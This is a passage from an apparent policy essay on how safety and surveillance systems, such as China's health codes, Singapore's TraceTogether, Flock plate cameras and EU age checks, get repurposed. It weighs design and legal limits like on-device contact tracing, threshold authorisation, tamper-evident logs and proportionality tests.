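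Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, or about $10 million each, and that a full national system would cost $50 billion to $75 billion over five years. Stanger says the idea already works in Taiwan, but the example is a public deliberation in which 447 citizens discussed online how platforms should deal with deepfake scams. It shows that ordinary people can help write rules for AI, but not that a library can run a service people would choose over ChatGPT.

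A federation would also need an AI model. New laptops can run fairly capable ones, so a library could keep its own copy of a published model, which no company could switch off. If the library rented a stronger model from a company, its board could set local rules, but the service would still depend on that company. For example, a service that ran on Fable 5 would have stopped working on 12 June.

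## How do safety systems come to be used for other purposes?

The US government was able to cut off worldwide access to two AI models in June 2026 because Anthropic could already switch them off. Function creep often starts this way. Somebody builds a control for a reason most people accept, and somebody else notices other uses for it. The new use may be welcome. Few drivers, for example, would mind if police used a toll camera to find a kidnapped child. But drivers accepted the camera as a way to collect tolls, and usually nobody asks them whether they accept its other uses.

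### Red codes for angry savers

During the COVID-19 pandemic, people in China had to show a green health code on their phones to enter public places. The authorities were supposed to give red codes, which barred entry, only to people with the virus and their close contacts. In April 2022, four small banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. In June, many customers who wanted to protest in Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, found that their codes had turned red.

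The city's anti-corruption authority later counted 1,317 depositors with red codes, according to Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga*. Only 446 were in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 had scanned the city's code from elsewhere. Two officials in the epidemic-prevention department had made the decision without authorisation and told three others to carry it out, including the head of an office for "stability maintenance" and an employee of the city's Big Data Bureau.

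None of these uses needed a new law or a new machine. Without the health codes, keeping the depositors away from the banking regulator's office would have taken a line of police officers, whom anyone could have filmed. Turning the codes red took only a handful of officials and could stop people before they left home.

*Chinese officials punished for changing health codes of bank depositors* (The Star, 2022) reported that the city announced the punishments on 22 June. Two days later, a national health official insisted that the codes were only for epidemic control, according to *Authorities adamant that health codes must be used for COVID prevention only* (Zhang, 2022). But the city did not explain how its officials had obtained the banks' customer data, and Sixth Tone reported the next month that red codes were still appearing on depositors' phones. Punishing five people had left the system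 as easy to misuse as before. The scandal came out because so many people lost their green codes at once, and it might never have made the news if only ten had.

### Records that match

A health app has no list of bank customers, so the officials also needed the banks' records and a way to match them to people's codes. Matching is easy when databases share an identifier, such as an identity number or a number plate. Five such databases form 10 possible pairs, and 20 form 190. The possible uses grow much faster than the number of databases, and it is unlikely that anyone reviews every pair in advance.

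The Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, is an extreme example. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes how it combines biometric, medical, utility and location data on the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority, and also draws on a database of second-hand cars.

The original system may not have had a safety purpose. According to Sania and colleagues, Moscow introduced Sfera, a facial-recognition system in its metro, to make paying fares quicker. Sfera also uses data from public services, local administration and passport records. By 2022, police had detained 141 Moscow residents over protests after identifying them through Sfera. The true number may be higher, because detainees don't always learn how the police found them. Many past protesters said police arrested them shortly before major holidays,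 when no protest had yet taken place.

### Exceptions for the police

A law can limit data to a particular purpose, but its effect depends heavily on the wording. A law that allows any use for "public safety" rules out very little, since nearly everything the police do fits that description. A promise to use data only for tracing infections is much narrower, but it fails if another law overrides it.

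Singapore's contact-tracing system came to be used for other purposes. In March 2020 the government launched TraceTogether, an app that used Bluetooth to trace contacts. Ministers said the data would be used only for this. By January 2021, nearly 80% of residents had the app or a small token that did the same job.

On 4 January a minister told parliament that the police could obtain the app's data for criminal investigations. Singapore's criminal procedure code lets officers demand data they need for a case, and it made no exception for the app. Another minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, had promised otherwise, and said he had not been thinking of the code when he did. The police had used the power to seek the app's data once, in a murder case, and had learned nothing useful because the suspect had not installed the app.

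After a public outcry, parliament passed a law in February that limited police access to seven categories of serious crime, including murder, kidnapping and terrorism. Officials who misused the data could go to prison. The law was an improvement, but it still broke the original promise. A complete ban would have hindered the police little, judging by the one search they had made.

Russia's exception is much wider. Sania and colleagues report that its 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence, national security and law enforcement from its limits on handling, keeping and transferring the data. The limits therefore don't apply to the bodies that can use facial data to arrest people.

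### Emergencies that leave something behind

People accept controls in an emergency that they would otherwise resist, and some of those controls remain after it ends. The American economic historian Robert Higgs described this as a ratchet in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987). During a war or a depression, a government takes on new powers. Afterwards it gives some of them back, but not enough to return to the path it was on before. If a government gained ten powers in every crisis and gave up seven afterwards, it would have 15 more powers after five crises, even though it gave up most of the new ones each time.

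New powers give some people a reason to keep them, such as the staff who administer them and the firms that supply the equipment. The public also gets used to them. The United States began withholding income tax from most wages in 1943 to help pay for the war, and still withholds it today. The EU's "temporary" permission to scan private messages also fits this pattern, and Russia's mobile internet shutdowns may too.

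The theory is hard to test, because nobody can observe how large a government would have become without the crisis. Ageing populations and rising incomes have also made governments grow. Some emergency powers do end. Britain introduced identity cards in 1939 and kept them after the war, and police came to ask for them routinely. In December 1950 a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his. The High Court upheld his conviction, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law in this way, and the government scrapped the cards in February 1952.

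That took almost seven years from the end of the war in Europe, and it depended on Willcock being able to refuse a police officer and then argue his case in court. If his car had been built not to start without a valid card, there would have been no offence and no court case, which is the danger Rich saw in making crimes impossible.

### When is "this will lead to that" a good argument?

Opponents of a safety system often say that it will lead to something worse, and supporters often dismiss this as the slippery slope fallacy. The American law professor Eugene Volokh thinks both sides judge too quickly. His paper *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003) asks how a decision that a person likes could make it more likely that other people will later make one that the person hates. The people who make the later decision may see the difference between the two and not care about it, so the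 usual reply that anyone can tell them apart doesn't answer the concern.

Volokh's "cost-lowering" slope fits automated systems best. In an example adapted from his discussion of street cameras, with invented numbers, a city could install cameras only to find stolen cars, or also use them to track every driver. The cameras cost $10 million, and tracking software costs another $1 million. The voters fall into three groups.

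| Voters | Share | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy-minded | 40% | Stolen cars only | No cameras | Track everyone |
| Pro-police | 35% | Track everyone | Stolen cars only | No cameras |
| Thrifty | 25% | No cameras | Track everyone | Stolen cars only |

The thrifty voters think finding stolen cars is worth $6 million and tracking another $3 million, so neither system is worth its full price to them. If the city proposed tracking from the start, 65% would vote for no cameras. Instead, it proposes cameras for finding stolen cars, and 75% vote in favour, including the privacy-minded. When someone proposes the tracking software a year later, the $10 million has already been spent. The thrifty voters now see $3 million of benefit for $1 million, and tracking wins with 60% of the vote. This is the outcome the privacy-minded wanted least, and their vote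 for the cameras helped bring it about.

Privacy-minded voters could have prevented tracking by opposing the first cameras, but then the city would have lost a system that three-quarters of its voters preferred to no cameras. Volokh calls this kind of loss the "slippery slope inefficiency" in *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*. A rule that reliably forbade tracking would let privacy-minded voters support the cameras safely. In *Being Alert to the Slippery Slope Risk*, Volokh treats constitutions as one way to provide such a barrier.

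If people evade a restriction, the government may also want a harsher one to enforce it. After Russia's approved list leaked, for example, the ministry ordered listed sites to move to separate addresses. A justification for one use can also be extended to others. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* argues that slippery slopes in law work mainly through argument, because legal decisions need reasons. If police may search contact-tracing data in a murder case because murder is serious, someone will argue that the same reason applies to kidnapping.

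The argument that one measure will lead to another is sound when the person making it can say who would take the later step and how the earlier one makes it cheaper, easier to justify or more popular. In *Slippery Slope June*, Volokh uses the claim that gun registration might lead to confiscation. That claim at least has a mechanism, since a register could make confiscation cheaper by letting police look up where the guns are. By the same test, the fear that the government will use alcohol sensors to track drivers is much better founded for cars with an internet connection.

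Even a sound slippery slope argument shows only a risk. If the first cameras raise the chance of universal tracking from 5% to 30%, voters should count a quarter of the harm of tracking as a harm of the cameras, which may still be worth having. The order of events also doesn't prove that one restriction led to another. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, Volokh's conclusion to the series, describes a health official in Princeton, New Jersey, who was concerned in 1993 about children's access to cigarette machines and denied that there was any slippery slope to a total ban on smoking in public places. The same commission later banned smoking in restaurants and taverns, but many other places also banned smoking, so Princeton might have done so anyway.

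### Six systems in six countries

Sania and colleagues looked for features that make a system useful for repression, whatever kind of government runs it. They compared six AI systems, using public sources such as journalists' investigations, technical audits, procurement notices and official statements.

| System | Where | Official use | Main concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flock number-plate cameras | United States | Solving crimes | Vague search reasons, and weaker oversight of private owners |
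| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom | Finding suspects | Wide police discretion and a patchwork of guidance |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam | Detecting welfare fraud | More false flags for non-Dutch applicants |
| Lavender | Gaza (Israeli army) | Identifying militants | 10% error rate, and checks that took about 20 seconds |
| IJOP | Xinjiang | Finding security threats | Mass data linking, and targeting of Uyghurs |
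| Sfera | Moscow | Metro fare payment | Detention of protesters |

The researchers followed each system through ten stages. They asked who had the idea, how officials justified the system to the public and bought it, who designed it, and which other systems it connected to. They also examined its testing, launch, outside oversight and built-in safeguards, and what had happened to it since.

They compared their findings with six features of authoritarian practice drawn from political science: coercive capacity (how far the executive monopolises force), the erosion of accountability, "symbolic safeguards" that exist on paper but restrain nobody, control of information, repression in anticipation of dissent, and "boundary control" (sorting people into categories that exclude some of them).

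Sania and colleagues found no clear division between democracies and autocracies in the enabling features, although they had expected large differences. For example, Lavender's human check and Flock's requirement to give a reason for each search were both largely symbolic, and weak legal limits helped the police in both London and Moscow. The systems also did not have to be advanced. In Xinjiang, simple rules determined who was detained, even though sophisticated cameras collected much of the data.

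They also found that a system can escape oversight even without strong central control. Sfera and IJOP are centralised, so few institutions can veto what the authorities do with them. Flock's network is split among police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations, and each can leave responsibility to someone else.

The study shows that democracies can build systems with dangerous features, but not that the type of government makes little difference. The researchers chose six surveillance and predictive-policing systems, not a random sample, and treated them as comparable despite enormous differences in purpose and harm. They recorded whether a feature was present rather than how much damage it did. Amsterdam scrapped its system after audits, while Moscow kept expanding its own. Sania and colleagues left the features that restrain misuse for later work, so their comparison can't explain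 this difference. They did most of their research in July and August 2025, and at least one of the six systems has changed a good deal since.

### Flock's cameras

Flock Safety makes roadside cameras that record each passing car's number plate, make and colour, and the time and place. It has over 120,000 cameras across the United States, according to Axios' *Behind the massive blowback against Flock cameras* (2026). Rankin and Lauer (2026), in *Flock Safety says it will totally be better*, report that police credit the cameras with helping to find missing people and track suspects in violent crimes. Most police forces let others search their data, so an officer in one town can look for a car across the country without a warrant.

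Officers must enter a reason for each search. The American digital-rights group EFF obtained records of more than 12 million searches made between December 2024 and October 2025. More than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches in total, some with only the word "protest" as the reason. These made up fewer than one search in 12,000, and some concerned threats against the protesters. But for about 20% of searches, officers entered a reason as vague as "investigation". If that share holds for the whole set, the records don't show what some 2.4 million searches were for.

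The everyday uses are better evidence of function creep, because officers openly recorded them. In May 2026 EFF reported that school police in Buford, Georgia, had run more than 375 searches to check whether pupils lived in the district. These made up over half of their searches between January 2025 and March 2026, and some covered more than 5,800 camera networks. The district said that residency fraud was a persistent problem, but few people would install a national network of cameras to solve it. Several other forces ran searches for job background checks, and 26 agencies looked up drivers over noise complaints. Officers can run extra searches like these with almost no effort once the cameras are installed.

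Some officers have used the network for personal reasons. According to Rankin and Lauer, The Washington Post found nearly 50 cases in which officers were accused of or charged with unauthorised use, often to track partners, former partners or relatives. The criminologist Ian Adams told Rankin and Lauer that anyone with police experience could have foreseen such "curiosity searches", which had already been a problem with an FBI database.

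The cameras also make mistakes. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact*, published by The Record, cites an official audit in Los Angeles alleging that police investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

Responsibility is hard to assign, much as Sania and colleagues argue. *Class action claims Flock shared California drivers' plate data with ICE* (Richards, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that Flock let federal and out-of-state officers search Californian data, which state law prohibits. According to TechSpot, Flock says that its customers decide who has access and that it has barred federal agencies from its national and state search tools. But EFF found that local officers had run searches for federal immigration agents or lent them logins. The company can blame the police force, which may not know what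 one of its officers did.

San Diego police bought Nova, another Flock product, without putting it through the city's public review process for surveillance technology. They said Nova was exempt, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In November 2026 the city council voted unanimously to shut off the Flock cameras, the campaign site DeFlock The USA reported.

The Record reports that more than 90 cities and counties ended Flock contracts in August 2026 alone, and that Florida barred number-plate readers from state highways. *Flock is going from the center of the surveillance debate* (Gioino, 2026) reports that two Arizona cities, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, cancelled theirs on the same day. Sania and colleagues argued that a fragmented network is hard to dismantle because no single body can decide to do it. That is true of the whole network, but fragmentation also gives opponents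 thousands of councils they can try to persuade, and people in Moscow have no comparable option.

Leaving Flock has limits, though. More than 200 local governments have ended contracts since 2021, but Flock has claimed to operate in over 6,000 cities, so perhaps 3% have left. Residents of the places that left still pass cameras in the next town. Some cities are switching to cameras from another company, Axon, as MPR News' *As Flock battles public scrutiny, other police surveillance companies see an opening* (2026) reports. Stanley (2026), in *Beware of Other License Plate Surveillance Companies Besides Flock*, warns that switching won't necessarily improve anything. According to The Washington Times (2026), no bill in Congress as of August would ban the cameras outright, although several would restrict how federal agencies use them.

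Flock announced new safeguards that month. From January 2027, officers will have to link each search to a case, and software will lock out those whose searches look abnormal. The standard period for keeping data falls from 30 days to seven. Robert Frommer of the Institute for Justice, a law firm that has sued over the cameras, called the changes "window dressing" because police would still decide whom to search for without asking a judge.

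He is right about the judge, but some of the changes are stronger than others. Savannah, Georgia, fired six police employees in August after Flock's audit tool, which was then voluntary, helped expose misuse. This is progress, because Sania and colleagues had described Flock as unable to detect abuse by its users. In *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, Volokh argues that rules are hard to sustain when they are burdensome to administer, as checking the reasons for millions of searches would be. Deleting the data after a week takes little work and leaves much less for a jealous officer to find.

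### Systems that stopped

SlimmeCheck is the only one of the six systems that its owners have formally dismantled. Amsterdam's welfare department built it to flag benefit applications that might be fraudulent. During testing, developers found that it wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship more often than others. In the city's pilot, the software did worse than the existing way of checking applications. Officials dropped it after a series of bias audits.

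Amsterdam had evidence that outsiders could examine and an older system to return to, and it stopped before the new system had become part of ordinary work. Sania and colleagues recommend that governments set performance limits before a pilot begins, partly because a clear failure lets officials withdraw without embarrassment. SlimmeCheck is weaker evidence about function creep, because it failed at its original job and nobody had yet found another use for it.

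Contact-tracing apps are a better test of whether safety systems are put to other purposes, because tens of millions of people used them and the police had an obvious interest in the data. Most governments shut them down anyway. Norway suspended its app in June 2020, after the data-protection authority objected that it collected too much location data for too little benefit. England and Wales closed theirs in late April 2023, and Germany's stopped issuing warnings a few days later. Singapore wound down TraceTogether in early 2023 and deleted the data, except for the records in a murder case.

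In Germany, two widely used contact-tracing apps operated under the same law, but their designs affected whether police could obtain the data. Luca recorded visits to restaurants and other venues in a central system. In late 2021, police in Mainz obtained Luca data with help from local health officials and contacted 21 guests as possible witnesses to a man's fatal fall at a restaurant. The law forbade this use of the data, and prosecutors apologised. The government's own Corona-Warn-App used Apple and Google's design, which kept contact records on people's phones, so police had no central list to request.

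The apps were also easier to give up than a camera network. Warnings were of little use once people no longer had to isolate after meeting someone infected, and many had stopped opening the apps. Hardly any detectives had solved a case with the apps, whereas they search Flock's cameras every day. A council that wants to remove the cameras has to tell the police how to find stolen cars without them.

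## Which design choices limit what the controller can do?

The design of the Corona-Warn-App protected its users more reliably than the law protected Luca's users, because people can break a rule against misuse, but a controller cannot hand over data it does not have. *Decentralised Trust for the Digital Economy* (Goodell, 2021) describes the general aim as minimising the "control points that can be used to co-opt the system". Every way of doing this reduces safety somewhat, and a determined controller can usually undo it.

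### Who learns that two people met?

Suppose Anna and Ben sit together on a bus, and Anna tests positive for COVID-19 three days later. Their phones have been broadcasting frequently changing codes over Bluetooth, and each phone has stored the codes it received. Central and on-device contact-tracing apps work the same way up to this point.

In a central system, the server keeps a permanent pseudonym for each user and generates that user's changing codes from it. When Anna's phone uploads the codes it received on the bus, the server matches one to Ben and alerts him.

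Troncoso, Payer and colleagues proposed a design called DP-3T in *Decentralized Privacy-Preserving Proximity Tracing* (2020). Each phone makes its own codes, and Anna uploads the ones her phone sent rather than the ones it received. Ben's phone downloads them, finds a match and alerts him without telling the server.

The Apple–Google system is very similar. According to *SpreadMeNot* (2020), each phone derives a daily key from a secret key, and its 16-byte codes from the daily key. The calculation can't be reversed, so a stranger who records the codes cannot work out the key. When Anna reports her infection, her phone releases the daily keys for the days she was infectious, and other phones use them to recompute her codes.

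| | Central server | On the phone |
|---|---|---|
| Who makes the codes | The server | Each phone |
| What Anna uploads | Codes her phone received | Codes her phone sent, or the keys to them |
| Who finds the match | The server | Ben's phone |
| What the server learns | Which pseudonyms met, and when | Which codes belong to infected people |

Suppose police place Bluetooth receivers around a square before a march. Anyone with the central server's keys can turn each recorded code back into a pseudonym, and into a name if the system also stores phone numbers. *SpreadMeNot* warns that the holder of such keys could track every registered user. In the on-device system, the receivers collect strings the police can't interpret unless the sender later reports an infection. That system's server also can't map who knows whom, which a central server can do as more infected users upload their contacts.

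On-device tracing has privacy risks of its own. *Privacy-Preserving Contact Tracing* (2020) objects that DP-3T reveals too much about infected people to the public. Someone who notes who was nearby when each code arrived can later work out which of those people tested positive. *Privacy versus Public Health?* (White and van Basshuysen, 2021) repeats an example in which police capture a code at a burglary and then search suspects' phones for it. But these attacks require being near the target or having a suspect's phone, so using them on a whole population is much harder than searching one server.

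### What health services gave up

White and van Basshuysen think the larger drawback of on-device contact tracing was delay. A central app could let people report symptoms without waiting for a test, because the server can follow their contacts over time. If none of a person's contacts fell ill, the report was probably a false alarm, and the server could release those contacts from quarantine early. An on-device system can't do this check. They cite modelling in which half a day's delay can decide whether an epidemic is brought under control, and conclude that a central app may carry less ethical risk overall.

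Epidemiologists also lost data when Troncoso and colleagues removed data sharing for research from their design in May 2020. They argued that research was a separate purpose and that the records could not show who had infected whom anyway. The loss was only partial, since researchers later used digital contact-tracing data to estimate that households accounted for about 6% of contacts but 40% of transmissions.

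The app for England and Wales used the Apple–Google system. Kendall, Tsallis and colleagues (2023), in *Epidemiological impacts of the NHS COVID-19 app in England and Wales*, estimated that its contact tracing prevented about 1 million cases (range 450,000 to 1.4 million) and 9,600 deaths (4,600 to 13,000) in its first year. The ranges are wide partly because the app collected so little data that the researchers had to estimate how people responded to alerts. *Evaluation of the effectiveness of Washington State’s digital COVID-19 exposure notification system* estimates that a similar system prevented 64,000 cases in a year. *The epidemiological impact of the Canadian COVID Alert app* found a much smaller effect, with at most 10,894 infections prevented in six provinces over about five months.

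Controlled studies provide less support. *The Effectiveness of Contact Tracing to Reduce Transmission of Infectious Diseases* (Nunns, Febrey and colleagues, 2026) prioritised studies with a comparison group and found only five on COVID-19. One was a randomised trial in Cameroon, in which an app found no more cases than manual tracing. The app sent infected users' details to a tracing unit, so the trial provides little evidence about on-device alerts.

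Central apps have no better record than on-device ones. Over about six months in New South Wales, Australia's COVIDSafe found only 17 close contacts that ordinary tracing had missed, according to *Systematic scoping review of the implementation, adoption, use, and effectiveness*. But this wasn't a fair test of the central approach, because Apple and Google gave only on-device apps the tools to detect contacts accurately and keep running in the background. Britain abandoned its central app after failing to solve these problems alone. On-device apps probably prevented many infections, but nobody knows how many more a fast central app with the same tools would have prevented.

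### Keeping detection apart from enforcement

The on-device app tells Ben that he may be infected, and the health authority learns of it only if he contacts it. Troncoso and colleagues also chose not to check whether infected people stayed at home. China's health codes combined detection with enforcement, which helped a few officials in Zhengzhou misuse them. If one body detects a risk and another has to act on it, an official who wants to misuse the system needs the second body's help.

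Letting people ignore a warning makes the system less safe. Kendall and colleagues estimate that only 40% to 55% of app users who tested positive agreed to alert their contacts. Businesses could also easily turn a private warning into an entry ban without changing the app. Restaurants, for example, could refuse to admit anyone who would not show them the app's screen.

### Proving an age without a name

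Some safety systems have to check a fact about a person, such as their age or whether they have a driving licence. A passport proves its holder's age but also reveals their name. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) sets out three properties that a digital proof needs to avoid revealing more than the fact being checked. Selective disclosure means a website learns only that the visitor is old enough. Issuer unlinkability means that whoever issued the proof, perhaps a bank, can't tell where the visitor uses it. Verifier unlinkability means websites can't use the proofs to recognise a returning visitor.

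A simple system gives each phone a batch of single-use vouchers stating that the holder is over 18. Two websites can't tell from the vouchers whether they had the same visitor, because every voucher has a different serial number. But the issuer may record who received each number, and could then identify a website's visitors if the website handed over its vouchers. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this by letting the phone prove that it has a valid credential without showing the credential or any number the issuer would recognise. Even if the issuer and the website pooled their records under a court order, the proof would not identify anyone.

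The EU's age-verification app has had trouble meeting this standard. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen declared it "technically ready" on 15 April 2026, according to King & Spalding's *When Regulators Build the Age Verification App* (2026). Tech Policy Press reports that the app scans the user's face to match it against their identity document, and that officials say it relies on zero-knowledge proofs. But Lueks and colleagues had written in March that the "mini wallet" on trial in five member states did not guarantee unlinkability.

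The app also had more ordinary security flaws. heise online's *EU age verification app* reported that within hours of the announcement, the security consultant Paul Moore showed that he could crack the app in under two minutes and found sensitive data unprotected on the phone. Two weeks later, the European Commission (2026) urged member states to introduce the app quickly and have independent experts check its security. It also promised to publish a list of providers that meet its privacy and security standards. Lueks and colleagues want the law to require unlinkability and selective disclosure, because a vague duty of "privacy by design" would allow much weaker systems.

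Even a perfect proof of age wouldn't keep all children out. A VPN can make a phone appear to be in a country without age checks, and an adult can set up a child's phone with the adult's own proof. Stronger cryptography doesn't prevent this sharing, because the proof is genuine. Checking a visitor's age every time would make it harder for a child to use an adult's proof, but the checking company would usually learn which site the person was visiting.

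The age checks already in use have serious flaws too. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) surveyed 154 adult websites in four European countries and found that cheap, widely available methods could defeat many of the checks. They also cite reports that people in Britain used video-game characters to pass face checks. They argue that a check this easy to evade may not justify collecting adults' identity data. France and Italy require at least one "double anonymity" option, in which no single party can connect a person's identity with the site they visit. With vouchers, however, two parties might still make that connection by pooling their records.

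Anonymous proofs stop the controller from identifying people, but it can still exclude them. Lueks and colleagues warn that no technical barrier limits these tools to checking age, so a website could demand proof of nationality or residence status instead. The checks can also spread to more services. Burt's *EU Commission proposes broad scope for tiered age assurance* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would extend age checks to app stores, games and AI services. CNA's *How the EU's age-verification app for children would work* (2026) reports that the EU also plans to ban children under 13 from social media and use its age-verification app to check ages.

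A car-rental company could use the same kind of proof to confirm that a customer has a licence. But after a hit-and-run, the police would need the driver's name. The company could store the name encrypted and divide the keys among several independent people, so that nobody could read it alone.

### Three keys out of five

Under threshold authorisation, a command works only if a set number of independent key holders approve it. Troncoso and colleagues suggested a related technique, secret sharing, to protect Bluetooth codes from eavesdroppers. A phone would split each code into pieces, and a receiver would need a minimum number of them to rebuild it. They expected that, with suitable settings, a phone within five metres would rebuild the code within five minutes more than 99.9% of the time, while an ordinary receiver 16 metres away would do so less than 1% of the time.

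Threshold authorisation could also govern a remote stop command for cars. Suppose a car obeys the command only if at least three of five key holders have signed it. Each has a 10% chance of being willing to abuse the command and is reachable 95% of the time, independently of the others. There are ten ways to pick three people from five, so the chance that exactly three would abuse it is 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9², or 0.81%. Including the cases where four or five would, the chance that enough key holders would abuse the command is about 0.9%. The same method gives a 99.9% chance that at least three are reachable.

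| Signatures needed | Chance of abuse | Chance that enough holders are reachable |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder's | 10% | 95% |
| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99.99% |
| Three of five | 0.9% | 99.9% |
| All five | 0.001% | 77% |

Requiring three of five key holders is better than relying on one on both counts. But if all five obey one superior, who has a 10% chance of abusing the command, the risk returns to 10%. Even if only two of them share a superior who decides for both, the risk rises to about 2.8%, three times the risk with five independent holders.

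Honest key holders can also make the same mistake, for example if they all rely on one false police report. Checking the evidence takes time, which is a serious drawback in an emergency. Three people could investigate little in the two minutes that California allows robotaxi operators. The car itself also has to check the signatures. If the company's server checks them and then sends the car an ordinary stop command, whoever runs the server can skip the check.

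### When the driver or the car has to decide

An override lets a driver do something the system would otherwise block, so the controller can penalize the act afterward but cannot prevent it. How much safety is lost depends on who uses the override. Speed assistance can still prevent injuries when drivers can override it, but an unlimited override on an alcohol interlock would let drunk drivers start their cars. Recording each use would deter some of them. A controller can undermine an override by requiring approval for it or by punishing everyone who uses it, whatever their reason.

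With local fallback, a device that loses contact with the centre follows rules stored on board, so the controller can't stop people simply by withholding a signal. If one car needs permission from a server every morning and another drives unless it receives a valid stop command, a server failure strands the first but doesn't affect the second. The first car's owner depends on the controller's approval, as does the operator of a Russian website waiting for a place on the approved list.

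A car that runs until it receives a radio signal to stop is easier to steal than one that needs permission to run, because a thief can jam the signal. That risk may be acceptable for a car, but a drone that loses its signal near an airport should probably land. Designers have to decide whether it would be worse for a machine to stop or to keep running when it loses the signal. An unannounced software update can later reverse their choice by making the car require permission to run.

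### A record the controller can't rewrite

A controller can misuse even a well-designed system if nobody outside sees what the controller does. In a tamper-evident log, each entry includes a hash of the one before it, so altering an old entry changes every later hash, and anyone who saved a recent hash can detect the change. A public log of red health codes, with a reason for each, might have exposed the misuse in Zhengzhou even if it had affected only ten people.

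The log doesn't prevent abuse. Publishing details immediately could also warn a suspect or reveal where someone had been, so the controller could publish the hashes at once and the details some months later. The controller could still leave an entry out, so devices should refuse any command without proof that it was logged. Google's Chrome browser applies a similar rule to the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Vague entries are harder to prevent, as Flock's search records show.

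### Somewhere else to go

A controller has less power over customers who can leave. To leave, customers need a competitor to switch to, and they need to be able to take their data with them and keep using the devices they own. Stanger's proposal to let AI users move their history between providers would make leaving easier.

Being able to switch providers also helps dangerous people. If one AI company bans someone for planning an attack, that person can open an account with another. The companies could share a list of banned users, but then a person banned by mistake would lose access to all of them. Users may also have no real choice between providers that all depend on the same intermediaries, as Steam and itch.io depended on payment companies.

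Apple and Google are in a similar position with age checks. The EU's age-verification app runs only on Android or iOS, according to *L'application européenne de vérification d'âge sur les RS oblige tout le monde*. Lueks and colleagues generally prefer parental controls and checks on the device to digital wallets, because these controls and checks expose less data. They acknowledge that this approach would give the two companies still more market power.

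### Who controls the updates?

Most of these safeguards are software, so a controller who can update the software can remove them. An update could make a contact-tracing app upload everyone's contacts, or make a car's software accept one signature instead of three. Apple's two-country rule for its planned photo scanner had the same weakness.

Updates can also save lives. On 29 October 2020, a new version of the NHS app lowered its risk threshold for sending alerts. Kendall and colleagues report that each infected user then triggered 2.9 times as many alerts, and that the estimated preventive effect rose by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. A ban on updates would have prevented this improvement and would also leave security flaws like those in the EU's age app unrepaired.

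Manufacturers can build in a few limits that no update can change. A car without a radio can't receive a stop command, and a factory can store an alcohol limit in memory that nobody can rewrite. If the alcohol limit turns out to be wrong, the manufacturer has to recall the cars.

If a device needs updates, it could be designed to install only those signed by several independent key holders. It could also require each update to be listed in a public log, so that the controller can't send one person a different version from everyone else's. Publishing the source code also helps, but only if outsiders can confirm that the program on their phone was built from it. The EU app's code is open, but that alone doesn't show what a particular phone is running.

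A waiting period would give people time to object to an update that widens the controller's powers. Urgent security repairs would have to be exempt, and a controller could disguise a new power as a repair, so someone independent would need to decide which updates qualify for the exemption. A government could also order the key holders to sign an update. On a phone, Apple or Google could change the operating system, whatever rules the app followed.

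Deletion is more durable than any of these controls. DP-3T removes data from phones and the server after 14 days, and the system stops working once infected people no longer upload their codes. An update could make the app collect contacts for another purpose, but it could not recover those already deleted.

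## Which legal limits keep safety powers in check?

A government can order a company to remove a technical safeguard, so people who rely on the safeguard also need limits on what governments may order. Some powers have no technical safeguard. For example, a bank can freeze any of its accounts, and only the law limits when it may do so.

Courts in Canada, Europe and many other places use a proportionality test to judge restrictions on rights. The government has to prove that a restriction passes all four steps of the test, which concern its aim, effectiveness, breadth and overall balance of good and harm. Canadian courts call this the Oakes test, after a 1986 drugs case.

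### Freezing the protesters' accounts

In late January 2022, protesters drove hundreds of vehicles into Ottawa to oppose COVID-19 rules, including a vaccination requirement for truckers who crossed the US border. They blocked the city centre for weeks, while other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the federal government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used before. It then banned people from joining assemblies likely to cause serious disruption, and ordered banks to freeze the accounts of anyone involved "directly or indirectly".

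The RCMP, Canada's federal police, gave financial institutions information on about 57 people and organisations. Banks also had to keep checking their own customers and report what they found to the police or the intelligence service. According to the Federal Court of Appeal's *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), the RCMP told banks to "leverage the news" and use social media to work out who was involved. No judge had to approve a freeze or a disclosure, the police did not contact suspects first, and the order gave customers no way to challenge either.

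The court counted about 257 frozen accounts. In the Special Joint Committee on the Declaration of Emergency's *Evidence* (2022), a finance official reported about 280 frozen financial products, including credit cards, with a total of C$8 million. One payment company held C$3.8 million of that, so the others averaged about C$15,000 each. The banks had lifted every freeze made under the order by 24 February, the day after the emergency ended.

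Hardly anyone disputed the aim of ending the blockades. Police at one crossing had seized 14 firearms and charged four people with conspiracy to murder, though none was convicted of that charge. The freezes plausibly helped, since a protester who can't buy fuel has a reason to go home. But police arrested 196 people and removed 115 vehicles in the same week, so it is hard to say how much the freezes added. At this step, courts require only a rational connection between the measure and its aim, and governments usually meet that requirement.

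The government lost on the third step. The court said the government could have limited the protest ban to Ontario and Alberta, or to people who actually blocked traffic, as Ontario's own emergency rules did. Instead, the ban covered someone standing quietly on Parliament Hill and anyone who brought that person water. The government could also have stopped police from using the bank records to prosecute protesters without a court's permission, required stronger evidence before banks shared the records, and let customers contest the decision.

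In its defence, the government said the measures were brief, the crisis was urgent and the protesters' money came from all over the country. Exempting joint accounts would have let protesters keep spending through a spouse. The government also accused the courts of judging with hindsight. The court replied that the Act expressly lets ministers limit an emergency to part of the country, so they knew of that option at the time.

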